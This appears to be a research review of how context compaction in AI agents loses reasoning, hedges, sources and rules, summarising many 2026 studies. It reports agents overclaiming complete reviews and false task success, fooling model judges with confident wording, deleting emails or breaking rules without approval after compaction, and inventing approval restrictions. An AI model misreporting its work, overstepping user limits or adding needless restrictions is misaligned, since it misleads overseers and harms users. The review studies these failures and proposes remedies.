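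Other agents were wrong about whether a gap remained. One used pi-vcc's recall tool to read every entry from the period when the earlier agent made its decision. The tool can't retrieve reasoning, so it returned the searches and file contents but not the conclusions the earlier agent had drawn from them. The later agent wrote, "Now I have the complete context", and built a keyboard shortcut. It had looked in the right place, but it wrongly assumed that the tool could return everything.

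A partial lookup can also make an agent too doubtful. In another pi-vcc run, an incomplete result led the agent to write that something it had verified before the compaction had "never actually been verified". A third agent said that a detail came from the summary, but the summary didn't contain it.

The best result came from an agent that at first misremembered its own earlier conclusion. Using transparent-compact-pi, it wrote that it had concluded an extension couldn't intercept the copy, when it had actually concluded the opposite. It corrected this by querying the recovery tool, which returned the original plan from its old reasoning. The agent adopted that plan and finished in 22 minutes, compared with a median of 35 for that method.

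Few agents asked such questions. With transparent-compact-pi, 26 of 35 runs made a total of 37 lookups, but 29 of these were for exact tool output, such as a test command. Only eight were about the design or earlier decisions. Six of those eight returned the plan, and five of the six agents that received it adopted it immediately and kept to it. The sixth had asked late, after rereading the code without the plan in mind. It received the correct approach but still reported at the end that Pi's copy function couldn't be replaced.

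When the researchers removed the guidance, agents used the tool in fewer runs. None of their 37 lookups was about the design, although one happened to return the plan anyway. The guidance therefore seems to have changed what agents looked for, but its effect on the final outcome is uncertain. An agent may look up only a command it needs, and not what it had decided, if it knows that its history is shorter but not that its reasoning is missing.

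In *Why did Claude suddenly forget what had happened in a long chat?* (16 October 2026), the user EshAlora describes a thriller they had been playing with Claude models in a single chat since August. The chat had more than six thousand messages and had been compacted several times. After a compaction on 29 September, Claude Opus 5.5 continued the scene but was missing events from a few scenes earlier, and it guessed wrongly at one of them.

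The user then asked whether it could see anything from the past. Opus 5.5 replied that it could no longer see the earlier text and had only a brief summary and its own note files. This appears to have been correct, since data the user exported from the app shows that the stored transcript available to the model began at the compaction. The model also tried to read the chat with another tool, and reported getting back a message that the content was redacted. EshAlora did not have the tool's raw output, but a different Claude model, reading the same chat from elsewhere, reported the same message word for word. The user then retold the important events and the model wrote them down.

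Opus 5.5 could describe the gap by checking a summary, some notes and two failed lookups, none of which contained the missing event. It did so only after the user asked, when the wrong guess was already part of the story. One anecdote can't show how often this happens, but it does show that a model can correctly answer "What can you see?" without having taken the gap into account a moment earlier.

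Tests of agents' memory suggest that guessing is common. In *Ground Truth First* (2026), the most accurate memory system rarely admitted that it didn't know, and 93.9% of its errors were specific wrong answers, compared with 62.7% for the least accurate system. Its errors were therefore rarer but harder for a user to spot from the way it answered. *Correct Answers from Insufficient Histories* (2026) tested two models on histories that didn't contain enough information to settle the answer. Both often gave a definite value anyway, and some of these guesses happened to match the hidden correct answer, which made them look the same as memories.

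### Comparisons with human blind spots

Woolford and Suzuki compare the agents that defended the summary's verdict to people in experiments on *choice blindness*. In the original study, by Johansson and colleagues, people chose the more attractive of two faces, and the experimenters then secretly swapped the photographs. Participants noticed 13% of the swaps at the time. When they missed a swap, they often gave detailed reasons for a choice they had not made.

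Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, repeated this with people comparing two AI replies. Fifty participants each had four of their choices swapped on the page where they explained them, and 91% of the swaps went unnoticed. Wu then ran a similar test on 15 models, in which each model picked one of two replies and gave its reasons, and the user calmly said it had picked the other one. Nine of the models almost never accepted this false claim. The other six accepted it between 4.1% and 33.0% of the time.

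The models had an advantage over the people, because their first answer was still in their context. In a second version, Wu had them give only a label, such as "B", without reasons. Four of the 15 now accepted the false remark significantly more often, and DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models stayed near zero in both versions. So for some models, a recorded choice is much easier to overturn when the reasons for it are absent. This is similar to the situation after a compaction that keeps conclusions and drops reasoning.

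The comparison with choice blindness fits only in part. A participant who has just picked a face has some memory of it that could expose the swap, and Wu's models had the label in their context. An agent working from Pi's summary had nothing left that contradicted the verdict, so there was no mismatch for it to overlook. Like the human participants, though, it then defended a position as its own that it had never taken.

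Woolford and Suzuki's other comparison is with vision. Each eye has a blind spot where the optic nerve leaves the retina, but people don't see a hole there because the brain fills it in from the surroundings. Some patients lose half of their field of vision after brain damage. Those who are unaware of the loss report a whole circle when shown half of one, while equally impaired patients who know about their loss report only the half that is there. Woolford and Suzuki think a summary leaves an agent in the position of the unaware patients, because it reads smoothly and nothing in it marks where detail is missing.

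The comparison with patients who don't know about their loss fits individual claims better than the whole record. Pi announces every compaction, and nearly all the agents with summaries referred in some way to second-hand information. They knew that the history was incomplete but couldn't tell where. The verdict about copying looked as complete as any other line, and they had no reason to suspect that its basis had been cut. Removing the guidance didn't significantly reduce the number of successful runs, so it is also unclear how much awareness helps in practice.

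### How much weight one case can bear

The study is based on one decision in one session. The researchers chose the session because compaction had led the agent to contradict itself, so the failure rates don't show how often this happens in ordinary work. They looked for similar cases and found only a handful, all less clear. The case also suited a method that keeps the agent's visible prose, because that prose happened to include a useful sentence. Without such a sentence, the method might have done no better than the others unless the agent looked up its old reasoning.

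Woolford designed transparent-compact-pi, which could have biased the main results, but several safeguards reduce that risk. The researchers registered their hypotheses and the basic scoring definition in advance, and the scorers didn't know which methods were used. The researchers wrote the detailed scoring rules after the first registration, but based them on earlier pilot runs. The 90-minute limit slightly favoured transparent-compact-pi, but its advantage remained significant when the researchers scored the affected runs in other ways.

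The evidence about what agents said is weaker. It comes from an exploratory reading of their reasoning, done with help from AI tools after the scoring was complete and without the blind scorers used for the main results. Deciding whether an agent "treated a claim as its own" takes judgement, and the paper gives examples instead of a count. A model's written reasoning also doesn't reliably show what determined its actions. Terra's reasoning was hidden, so all the quoted statements come from one model.

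That model has 27 billion parameters and ran in a compressed form on one graphics card. The paper reports that transparent-compact-pi's advantage in retaining facts and commitments shrank with a stronger model, GPT-6.1 Sol, in an earlier study by Woolford. Frontier models may be better at working out how far to trust a summary, though the account of Opus 5.5 suggests that they don't always manage it.

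### Do agents report that nothing has changed?

No published study appears to have measured how often models say, after compaction, that they remember the earlier work or are carrying on without a break. The closest count is Woolford and Suzuki's 31 of 35, but it covers passing remarks in the agents' reasoning rather than answers to a question. The remaining four agents didn't mention the matter, so they didn't claim to be continuous.

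When an agent doesn't mention that its history was compacted, its silence is hard to interpret, partly because the harness may include an instruction to carry on as normal. Claude Code gives the agent a notice that a summary has replaced the earlier conversation and may be out of date, along with the location of the full transcript. The notice also includes an instruction to carry on "as if the break never happened", so an agent that continues without comment is doing what it was told. Models seldom comment even without such an instruction. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, fewer than 1% of any model's replies mentioned tampering when nobody asked about it.

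Factory's *Evaluating Context Compression for AI Agents* (2025) compared three ways of summarising coding sessions, including the company's own, and had GPT-5.2 grade the agents' answers to questions about the earlier work. The "continuity" score measured whether the agent could carry on without fetching information again, and all three methods scored between 3.67 and 3.80 out of 5. An agent that confidently followed a false summary might well carry on without fetching anything too.

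Factory also asked questions such as what the agent and user had decided about a particular issue. An agent can tell from such a question that a decision was made. The agents in Pi received no such hint, and none of those with summaries looked for the decision.

An agent can also seem to carry on normally when it has changed. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) studied agents with an assigned persona and found that an agent could return to normal conversation without returning to that persona. In other cases, users sometimes notice that the agent no longer seems the same. Ethayarajh (2026), in *The most hated part of Claude Code is compaction. But why?*, describes agents that make unverified assumptions about earlier work, drift from agreed plans and retry what has already failed. These are a user's impressions, but the drift from agreed plans matches what Woolford and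 Suzuki measured.

Agents can describe well, in general terms, what compaction does to their memory. In AI Village, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote, "My memory preserves the conclusions and discards the generative middle." DeepSeek-V3.2 predicted that the next day it would read its own memory, believe it, and "act as though the compression is lossless". Kozobarich also describes how agents in the Village once invented a document and spent a day searching for it. When humans told them it didn't exist, the agents treated the correction as gaslighting and pointed to their logs, which showed only that they had searched.

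## Why can a summary leave an agent surer than its evidence allows?

After compaction, some coding agents presented a summary's verdict as their own finding. An agent that does this can judge how certain the verdict was only from the summary's wording. If the summariser turned a guess into a plain statement, the agent can't tell it was a guess. Woolford and Suzuki note that a summary restates the agent's position in another voice, which can change what looks settled and how much caution seems necessary.

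### One doubt through two compactions

Suppose a user is preparing a release and writes, "I think Maya approved the database change, but I haven't checked." The message contains a claim (Maya approved the change), a source (the user's memory) and a hedge (the user hasn't checked).

At the first compaction, the summariser writes, "Maya approved the database change. Next step: run it." The summary keeps the claim but omits where it came from and that it was uncertain. The agent can't tell this approval from one that Maya gave in writing, and the "next step" gives it no reason to ask.

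At the second compaction, the summariser receives that summary and the newer messages, but not the user's original message. It writes, "Approvals obtained: database change (Maya)." This is a fair version of the text it received, so a checker comparing the two summaries would find no error. If the user asks whether the change has approval, the agent will probably answer yes, based only on the user's own unchecked memory.

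The instructions given to summarisers encourage this overconfidence. In *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, Min and Chen (2026) found that 21 of the 29 compaction prompts they collected from agent software call for decisions or next steps. OpenClaw's prompt specifies a "compact, factual summary" under five headings, none of them for unchecked claims. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, identifies memory rewriting as a point where a hedged finding can lose its hedge without anyone noticing.

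Conversational hedges, like the user's "I think", seem the most likely to be lost in a summary. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) counted hedges in transcripts of Japanese YouTube videos before and after a model summarised them. Conversational hedges tended to become rarer, while formal ones rose slightly or stayed about the same, depending on the set-up.

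### What memory products do with a passing remark

In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) tested products that store short "facts" from a conversation for use in later sessions. Two of these products, mem0 and LangMem, use a model to write the facts. For comparison, Kwon used a store that keeps each message word for word.

Kwon sent the products five versions of a message falsely claiming that someone called Alice was an admin. In one version, "Alice made admin last Friday" came between a complaint about the coffee machine and a goodbye. mem0 stored this as "Alice was promoted to admin around June 19, 2026." Both products turned all five messages into plain statements. When Kwon tried four different models as the fact-writer in mem0, each did the same for at least four of the five messages.

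The five messages were casual but contained no hedges such as "probably", although Kwon describes this as hedges disappearing. The products removed the signs that the claim was an offhand remark, and mem0 added a date that made it look like an official record. A smaller test of a third product, Zep, did use hedges, in claims about twelve people. Zep never stored "probably an admin" as a plain fact, but it stored rumours as plain facts in 11 of 12 cases. When a message named the source of a claim, Zep left out the source in all 12 cases.

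### Is it the wording or the source that matters?

A rewritten memory usually loses both its hedge and its source. To separate the effects of these losses, Kwon put differently worded memories directly into the context of an agent that decides on access requests. The agent could grant a request, deny it or pass it to a person. There were four levels of access: viewer, editor, admin and owner. The memories concerned Alice, who was really a viewer, but every memory described her as an admin. Kwon tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama-3.1-70B.

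| Wording of the false memory | Wrongly granted requests, range over five models |
|---|---|
| Plain statement | 81% |
| Plain statement, credited to a user | 47–81% |
| Plain statement, credited to the "system of record" | 81% |
| "Probably" | 0–40% |
| "Rumor has it" | 0–40% |
| "A user thinks" | 0% |
| "Recorded but never verified" | 0–1% |

The 81% figure reflects the mix of requests. When given a plain statement, the agents granted everything an admin may do and refused only what required an owner.

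Kwon concludes that agents respond to confident wording and not to the source. The claim about wording is well supported. A false memory that Alice was *only* a viewer made three models deny her legitimate requests every time, so the agents weren't simply inclined to say yes. It is less certain that agents ignore the source, because plain statements already produced the highest possible rate and the experiment therefore could not show whether an official source makes agents more trusting. It shows only that naming an ordinary user as the source rarely made them less trusting.

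The hedge "reportedly" had almost no effect. Four of the five models granted as many requests when told "Alice is reportedly an admin" as when given the plain statement. In a follow-up, GPT-4o-mini and Llama each wrongly granted 19 requests and never addressed the doubt in their reasons. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also wrongly granted 19, even though it addressed the doubt in 18 of them, often noting that nobody had verified the clearance.

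With memories written by mem0, adding the label "unverified" to a plain statement cut wrongly granted requests from 72% to between 28% and 52%, depending on the model. A stronger instruction not to trust the memory stopped the errors but made the agents refer every request to a person, even when the memory was correct. When Kwon instead told the fact-writer to keep the user's hedges, wrongly granted requests fell from 45% to 10%, and agents still acted on statements that users had made with confidence. Giving agents a reliable staff directory as well eliminated the errors in the three models tested.

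The same problem arises without a false message. In another test, Alice really had been an admin but lost the role in a session that the product never received. The stored fact looked current, and the agent wrongly granted 69% of requests with mem0 and 75% with LangMem. When the change appeared in the same session, both products recorded it and the agent granted none. These were small, constructed tests, so the percentages don't show how often such errors occur in practice.

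Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, studied how newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, lose track of where a claim came from. They built 350 pairs of histories. In one history of each pair the user stated a claim directly, and in the other it came only from another source, such as an outside report or the assistant's own suggestion. In 17.8% of the histories where the user hadn't stated the claim, the model wrote a memory that gave it more authority than its source justified, for example by recording a suggestion as the user's decision.

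That average includes claims the models dropped. They kept only 26.0% of the claims, and about two-thirds of those lost their source and gained authority. When the researchers required the models to keep the claim, it gained authority in 55.8% of all cases. This fell to 9.9% when they also told the models to record who had made the claim, how certain it was and whether the user had endorsed it. The models kept the claim about as often with this instruction as without it, so a short memory can include both a claim and its source.

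Labels also worked better here than in Kwon's tests. In a run from conversation to action, labelling each memory by its level of authority reduced unauthorised actions from 16.9% to zero. One likely reason is that a label such as "unendorsed" bears directly on what the agent may do with a memory, while the agent has to work that out from "a user states".

### When a wrong memory is worse than none

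*Manufactured Confidence* builds on *Reclaim Evaluation*, in which Kwon compared a memory containing a wrong answer with an empty one. In an example from that study, someone buys seven notebooks at $4 each and nine pens at $2 each, for a total of $46. In the first session, a false note that the nine pens cost $27 leads the model to answer $55. In the next session, the user tells the model that the subtotal for the pens is wrong and asks it to check.

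The model can't work out the right answer from a memory that contains only "the total is $55" or from an empty memory, so declining is the best response in both cases. Yet four of eight models gave a wrong total more often with the $55 memory than with the empty one, by between 17 and 83 percentage points. They often repeated the figure from memory, even though the user had just told them it was based on a mistake.

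The other four models, from OpenAI and Anthropic, declined to give a total as long as they could answer in ordinary text, whether their memory contained the wrong total or was empty. When Kwon required them to fill in a number, as many tools do, they gave the inherited wrong total 72% to 100% of the time, but never when the memory was empty. A model that admits in conversation that it can't verify a figure may still enter that figure in its next tool call.

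When the memory stored the prices and quantities instead of the total, the two models that Kwon tested most fully reached the right answer at least 99% of the time.

### Tracing failures back to the summary

Min and Chen looked for such errors in ordinary agent tasks, without planting any. They used AppWorld, a set of simulated apps in which an agent sends messages, makes payments and edits notes. GPT-5.6 Luna attempted each of 90 tasks three times and also wrote the summaries, using OpenClaw's prompt.

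An entry in a summary counted as supported if its content came from a tool's output or from the previous summary. By this measure, 17.9% of 26,881 entries lacked support. The share was 3.4% for exact identifiers such as file paths, 21.0% for decisions and 67.7% for open tasks. A separate model made these judgements and tended to be too strict, so the true figures are probably lower.

The researchers then traced the causes of 44 failed runs, setting aside 9 because the task's official solution was faulty. In 29 of the other 35, the agent caused the failure by acting on a specific entry in the summary. Of those entries, 22 had no support in any tool output, 3 contradicted a tool's output, and only 4 were supported.

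In one task, a user asked the agent to reply to a friend with movie titles "as per their request". The summariser recorded this as a task to send "the comma-separated movie list", and the agent sent every title, including those the friend hadn't asked for. In another, the user wanted a copy of yesterday's habit log, "except I did not meditate today". The summariser wrote that the agent had decided to leave meditation out, so the agent deleted the line instead of changing the entry to "no".

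An agent following a summary entry before it fails does not by itself show that the entry caused the failure, because agents follow entries in successful runs too. Agents failed the meditation task in two of three runs, but succeeded in the third with the same entry in the summary. The 35 failures were also concentrated in a few kinds of task, and nine came from variants of the same task. AI models traced the failures to entries, although two independent rounds agreed on which failures followed an entry.

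In a sample of 300 decisions and open tasks, 90.6% of the unsupported entries were correct, compared with 92.2% of the supported ones. But the agent has difficulty telling a sound inference from a harmful misreading, because they look the same in the summary.

Only about a fifth of the unsupported decisions and open tasks reappeared in the next summary with the same wording, but each new summary contained about four, so the summariser was mostly producing new ones instead of passing on old ones. This count would miss a reworded claim like Maya's approval. Such a claim would also count as supported from the second summary on, because the first summary would be its source.

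### Removing entries that have no source

Min and Chen turned their check into a filter. After each compaction, software splits the summary into entries and finds the most relevant passages in the tool outputs. A separate judging model then estimates the probability that each entry has a source. The software deletes entries that score below 50% and leaves the rest unchanged. The filter removed 13% to 21% of entries in new tests on AppWorld and on OfficeBench, which covers documents, spreadsheets and email.

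| Test and agent | Solved in all three runs: before | After | Average success: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, GPT-5.6 Luna | 64.3% | 73.2% | 76.8% | 82.1% |
| AppWorld, MiniMax-M3 | 55.4% | 62.5% | 74.8% | 78.0% |
| OfficeBench, GPT-5.6 Luna | 68.4% | 73.7% | 78.9% | 80.0% |
| OfficeBench, MiniMax-M3 | 74.7% | 76.8% | 84.2% | 83.2% |

The gains on AppWorld are substantial, but the smallest gain on OfficeBench is two tasks out of 95. In the meditation task, the agent succeeded in all three runs after the filter deleted the false decision.

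The filter worked less well when the model that wrote the summary also judged it. The share of tasks solved in all three runs fell below the unfiltered level in three of the four settings. When the researchers repeated the same requests five times, this judge gave inconsistent verdicts on about 8.6% of entries, compared with 2.1% for the separate judge. A model's judgement of which parts of its own summary have support is therefore a poor substitute for an outside check.

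The filter also depends on the agent still having the user's original instruction, as it did in these tests. When the filter deletes a bad restatement, the agent falls back on the original wording. If compaction had also removed the original, deleting the restatement could leave the agent with no version of the instruction.

### A study that found far fewer errors

Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, counted a narrower kind of error, in which an agent misstates in its summary what it is allowed to do. The tasks involved updating records, publishing reports and changing code. Each had a list of permissions that specified which actions needed approval. An agent worked for several steps and wrote a summary, then a fresh copy of the agent continued with only that summary and the system prompt.

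On tasks that Chu held out for testing, Qwen3-8B invented a restriction in 1.2% of its summaries and gpt-oss-20b in 2.4%. Qwen3-8B included a false authorisation in 0.1% and gpt-oss-20b in 1.3%. These rates are probably underestimates, because the two AI readers checked only the summaries that a rule-based program had flagged.

To test whether the restrictions mattered, Chu reran the second agent from the same point with the false sentences replaced by neutral filler. If those sentences affected the agent's behaviour, it should have asked for approval less often without them. In the main planned test, it asked in 126 of 148 runs with the original summary and in 119 with the filler, a difference that could easily be chance (*p* = 0.58). In a follow-up, it asked in 121 of 156 runs with the original summary and in 106 with the filler (*p* = 0.027). That result came mostly from one model, and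 leaving out either of two groups of cases made it non-significant.

False authorisations had a clearer effect. In one session, Ben Mehta approved the renaming of a folder and then withdrew his approval. The summary still listed his approval, and the next agent renamed the folder in two of four runs, but never when filler replaced the sentence about his approval. Across two sets of tests, replacing such sentences cut unauthorised actions from 24 to 7 of 120 runs, while replacing other sentences made no difference. Chu combined those sets after seeing the results, and a later set showed a smaller drop, from 17 to 11 of 48 runs.

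### Why the rates differ

The figures from these studies look contradictory partly because they count different things.

| Study | What counts as an error | Counted as a share of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhan and colleagues | A claim gains authority | Histories built to contain such a claim | 17.8% |
| Min and Chen | An entry has no source in tool outputs or the last summary | Summary entries | 17.9% |
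| Chu | The record contradicts a stated restriction or authorisation | Summaries | 0.1–2.4% |

Different definitions probably account for most of the gap. OpenClaw summaries averaged about 40 entries, and Min and Chen counted any entry without a source, even a correct inference. They also didn't accept the user's request as a source, so an accurate note of what the user wanted could count as unsupported. Chu counted only statements about permissions that the record contradicted.

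The figure of 29 in 35 is high because it covers only failed runs. About 11% of all 270 runs failed after the agent acted on a specific entry. That is still a serious problem, but it doesn't mean that most summaries mislead agents.

Model size doesn't explain the difference in any simple way. Chu's two main models were small, but two larger ones invented restrictions at similar rates, 1.3% and 1.7%. A third, Kimi K2.6, did so in only 0.3% of summaries.

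Removing sentences may have helped more in Min and Chen's study than in Chu's because the tasks differed. Min and Chen's agents could go back to the user's instruction. Chu's second agent had never seen the user's instruction, and most of the false restrictions arose after the first agent had asked to act on the wrong target and been refused. With the restriction gone, the second agent still didn't know the right target, so it had reason to ask. When Chu replaced the false restriction with the true permission, including the target, requests in the main test fell from 126 to 43 of 148 runs.

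### Where invented restrictions come from

In the tasks Chu used to develop the study, 46 of 64 false restrictions matched an earlier guess by the agent that linked the action with approval. Of those guesses, 28 were hedged, such as "Before publishing, I might need approval". The summary could then list getting approval as a next step.

Losing a hedge in compaction can't be the whole explanation for at least some of the cases, because Qwen's earlier reasoning was not in its context when it wrote the summary. Qwen may have made the same guess again from the same prompt, this time without the hedge, much as Min and Chen's summariser kept producing new unsupported entries.

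A vague line in the agent's instructions, "Some actions need approval," probably led to the false restrictions. Chu replaced it with a line stating that an action needs approval only if the rules or the user's request call for it. The share of summaries with a false restriction fell from 5.0% to 1.8% on the development tasks and from 1.8% to 0.3% on the held-out test tasks. Agents asked for approvals they needed about as often, in 2,205 of 3,840 runs before the change and 2,199 after it. The new line was true in every task, but where some approval rules are unwritten, it could stop an agent from asking when it should.

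### What an agent's confidence can indicate

Kwon, Chu, and Min and Chen mainly measured agents' behaviour rather than their stated confidence. Tests of stated confidence give little reason to rely on it, even without compaction. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) compared three ways of asking agents how confident they were, and all three produced figures consistently higher than the agents' success rates. Agents still tended to succeed more often when they reported higher confidence, so the figures were useful for ranking.

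Compaction can weaken even that use. If a summariser writes "Maya approved the change" both when Maya put it in writing and when the user only thought she had, the agent has no reason to be more confident in the first case. Its confidence can reflect how clearly the summary states the claim and whether anything else in the context conflicts with it, but not how good the lost evidence was.

A low rating is also hard to interpret. It may reflect a real hedge that the summariser kept, or a general warning that makes the agent doubt accurate memories too. Nor does it guarantee caution. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, granted access based on a clearance it had just called unverified. A user can learn more by asking the agent what evidence supports the claim. If the agent quotes a test result still in its context, the user can check it, but if it can quote only the summary, its confidence depends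 on the summariser's.

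## What do tests of behaviour reveal that self-reports miss?

After compaction, an agent can check its work only against the user's instructions that are still in its context. If the summary left out the rule "never deploy on Fridays", the agent could deploy on a Friday and report that it broke no rules, because it broke none that it can see. A program that checks the deployment date against the user's original message would catch the mistake.

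The basic argument for checking agents from outside is that a self-report comes from the same shortened context that lost the information, while an outside check can use the full history, the files the agent changed or an answer known in advance. The argument assumes that missing information is what makes self-reports wrong and that a checker with more information will use it, but both assumptions are only partly true.

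### Wrong reports with nothing missing

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models review jobs, such as auditing a billing service's code or vetting a set of mathematical proofs. They asked each agent to report how it had scoped its review. The files for each job fitted in every model's context window.

The researchers then compared each report with the record of tool calls. They counted a file as read if the agent, or a subagent working for it, had received even one line found in no other file. By this lenient standard, agents left at least one file unread in 774 of 1,140 runs (67.9%).

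| What the agent reported after an incomplete review | Share of the 774 runs |
|---|---|
| A complete review | 52.8% |
| Nothing about the gap | 27.5% |
| That the review was incomplete | 19.6% |

Claude Opus 5 gave a misleading report (either of the first two kinds) after 59% of its incomplete reviews, and GPT-5.6 Luna did so after 96%. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the faults the researchers had planted in the files, while agents that had opened every file missed 32.4%.

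Smyth and colleagues made the jobs demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce false claims, so the rates don't apply to agents' work in general. Still, restoring lost context would not by itself make self-reports reliable. The researchers suggest that training may reward reports that look complete, but they did not test this.

They did test delegation, which resembles compaction because the main agent receives a subagent's report instead of the text the subagent read. Requiring agents to use subagents increased the number of complete reviews, but where gaps remained, agents failed to disclose them in 83% to 100% of runs, depending on the model. The Claude models gave misleading reports on incomplete reviews more often with delegation than without it. This could be because the main agent trusted its subagents' reports, but the experiment did not isolate the cause.

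### Checkers that believe the report

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) compared agents' claims of success with graded results. In one set of tests, tau2-bench, agents handle simulated customer-service requests, and a program grades each run by the final state of the database. In 616 of 1,730 failed runs (36%), the agent claimed to have done what the customer wanted. One airline agent, for example, announced a refund that the database had no record of. Agents admitted failure in another 753 failed runs, and their messages in the rest were ambiguous.

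The rate of false claims was 45% for airline tasks and 47% for retail tasks, but 3% for telephone company tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result. This suggests that agents make fewer false claims when someone else can see the outcome, although one kind of task isn't enough to establish the cause.

Advani then asked five models to judge from the transcript whether an agent had completed its task. A useful judge would rate a false claim of success as more suspicious than a true one. The best combination of judge and prompt did this for at most 65% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Giving the judges the official task specification did not raise the result above 65%.

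Confident closing language raised the judges' ratings whether or not the agent had succeeded. The judges were not good checkers even though they had the tool results as well as the closing message. A simple program that Advani trained on word patterns in graded runs ranked 83% of pairs correctly on new tasks. The program that graded the runs checked the database and not the agent's wording, so confident language did not affect its grades.

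### Rules that disappear from summaries

In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) tested whether agents still obey a rule after compaction. Each session opened with a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, followed by routine work and then a request that would break the rule. A program checked the agent's next tool call for a violation, such as an outside email address.

Chen tested seven models under seven conditions, with 27 episodes per model in each condition (1,323 in total). The models never broke the rule when it was fully visible, but they broke it in 30% of episodes after one ordinary compaction.

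| Model | Forbidden actions when there was no rule | Forbidden actions after the rule's context was compacted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 37% | 59% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 48% | 59% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 56% | 41% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33% | 19% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 63% | 4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 44% | 0% |
| All seven | 47% | 30% |

Chen suggests that compacting a rule can be worse than never stating it, because DeepSeek broke the rule more often after compaction than when there was no rule. Each condition had 27 episodes, so that difference could be due to chance, and the overall figures show the opposite pattern.

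To test whether the missing rule caused the violations, Chen had another model check whether each shortened context still contained it. Agents never broke the rule in the 90 episodes where it was still there, but broke it in 38% of the 315 episodes where it was missing. These counts cover five of the models and include episodes in which Chen had planted text to push the rule out. When a panel of three judges rechecked 81 compacted episodes, the rates were nearly the same, at 0% and 40%.

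The clearest evidence comes from changing only whether the context includes a rule. GLM-5.1 broke the rule 60% of the time when given a summary that omitted it, but never after Chen put the rule back into that summary. The model also always obeyed the rule in a context of 5,900 tokens that had not been compacted, so length alone wasn't the problem.

Tests of behaviour can also miss a lost rule. In 62% of the episodes where the rule was gone, the agent did nothing forbidden, so a test that looked only at its actions would have found no problem.

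Tests of behaviour can't easily show whether a summary kept a rule that the model would follow anyway. Four of the nine tasks involved actions that models often refuse even without a rule, such as disclosing a customer's social security number. Compaction raised violations by 6 percentage points on these tasks, compared with 50 points for ordinary company rules, such as a spending limit or a ban on emails in other languages. The smaller increase doesn't show that the summaries kept the safety rules, because a model that would refuse anyway behaves the same with or without them. Someone would have to read the summaries to find out.

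### The summariser or the agent?

One model can write a summary and another can continue from it, so Chen could test which of the two caused the violations. The table shows how often each pairing broke one of the five company rules.

| Summary written by | DeepSeek continues | GLM continues | Claude continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

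Chen concludes that the summariser, not the agent, drives the failure. The summariser's role is well supported. GLM's summaries kept violations low whichever model continued from them, and GLM broke the rule in about half of its runs when it worked from another model's summary. But the agent also mattered, because DeepSeek broke the rule almost three times as often as Claude when both worked from DeepSeek's summaries. With only 15 runs per pairing, the smaller differences mean little.

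GLM's good record also depended on the software that requested the summary. When Chen repeated the test with LangMem's summarising component, GLM broke the rule in 14 of 20 runs, so developers can't assume that a model that keeps rules in one harness will keep them in another.

The length of the summary also made a large difference. When Chen cut the limit from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule fell from 88% to 23%, and violations rose from 7% to 28%. The main experiment used a tight limit, so its 30% violation rate applies to aggressive compaction. But that rate is for a single compaction, and in a separate test violations reached 78% after four.

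### Keeping a rule and obeying it

An agent can break a rule even when the summary of its context includes that rule. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (*Lost in Context Compaction*, 2026) found cases of this in an experiment based on a reported incident where an OpenClaw agent deleted a user's emails despite being told to confirm first. They asked an agent running gpt-oss-120b to suggest emails for deletion and told it, "don't act until I tell you to." Once the context passed 100,000 tokens, the harness compacted it, and the user then sent a short message such as "continue".

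In all 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction. After compaction, it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions. The researchers also checked whether each summary still contained the instruction. Together, the two results divide the sessions into four groups.

| | Agent deleted emails | Agent deleted nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Summary had lost the instruction | 28 | 47 |
| Summary had kept the instruction | 2 | 23 |

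Checking only the agent's behaviour would have missed the loss in 47 sessions. In two others, the summary would have passed a check, but the agent later deleted emails. Some of the increase in deletions may also come from the word "continue", since the count of zero covers only the part of each session before the user said it.

In a second version, the user repeated the instruction in the first message after compaction. The agent still deleted emails in 13 of the 100 sessions, possibly because the summary had changed the task as well as dropping the rule. In the session that Wang and colleagues show in detail, the summary described the job as deleting promotional and spam emails, which conflicts with a rule to wait.

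The researchers then ran a broader test with 15 *side constraints*, which are instructions about how to do a task rather than what the task is. They added these to chats, tool-using sessions and research sessions of about 100,000 tokens. On average, the compaction methods kept only 17% of the constraints. GPT-5.4-mini kept 98% in its best case and 6.7% in its worst. Adding "This is an important constraint" helped somewhat, but retention was still far from reliable.

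Part of this loss comes from the artificial set-up. The researchers built each long chat from about 128 separate conversations and normally put the constraint in the first, where a summariser could easily mistake it for part of a finished topic. But they worded it to apply "for the rest of this session", so dropping it was still an error. In another test on real coding sessions, with 126 constraints already in the task descriptions, no method kept more than 28.6% of them.

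### Storing rules outside the summary

In Chen's remedy, *constraint pinning*, the harness stores each rule separately and puts it back into the context, word for word, after every compaction. In *Governance Decay*, this reduced violations to zero for all seven models and added only about 47 tokens. It also worked when the relevant rule was one of 16.

Chen also tested permitted requests, such as an email to a colleague or a purchase under the limit, because agents that refused everything would commit no violations either. Agents with a pinned rule completed 99% of these requests, compared with 90% for agents that had the rule in an ordinary, uncompacted context.

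Pinning works only for a rule that the harness can quote. If a user rejects two long progress reports, the agent might infer that they want short ones, but the user never wrote a sentence that the harness could pin. Rules also change, and a model can't reliably tell a genuine update from text that claims to come from the person in charge. Chen concludes that changes to pinned rules need a trusted channel outside the text the model reads.

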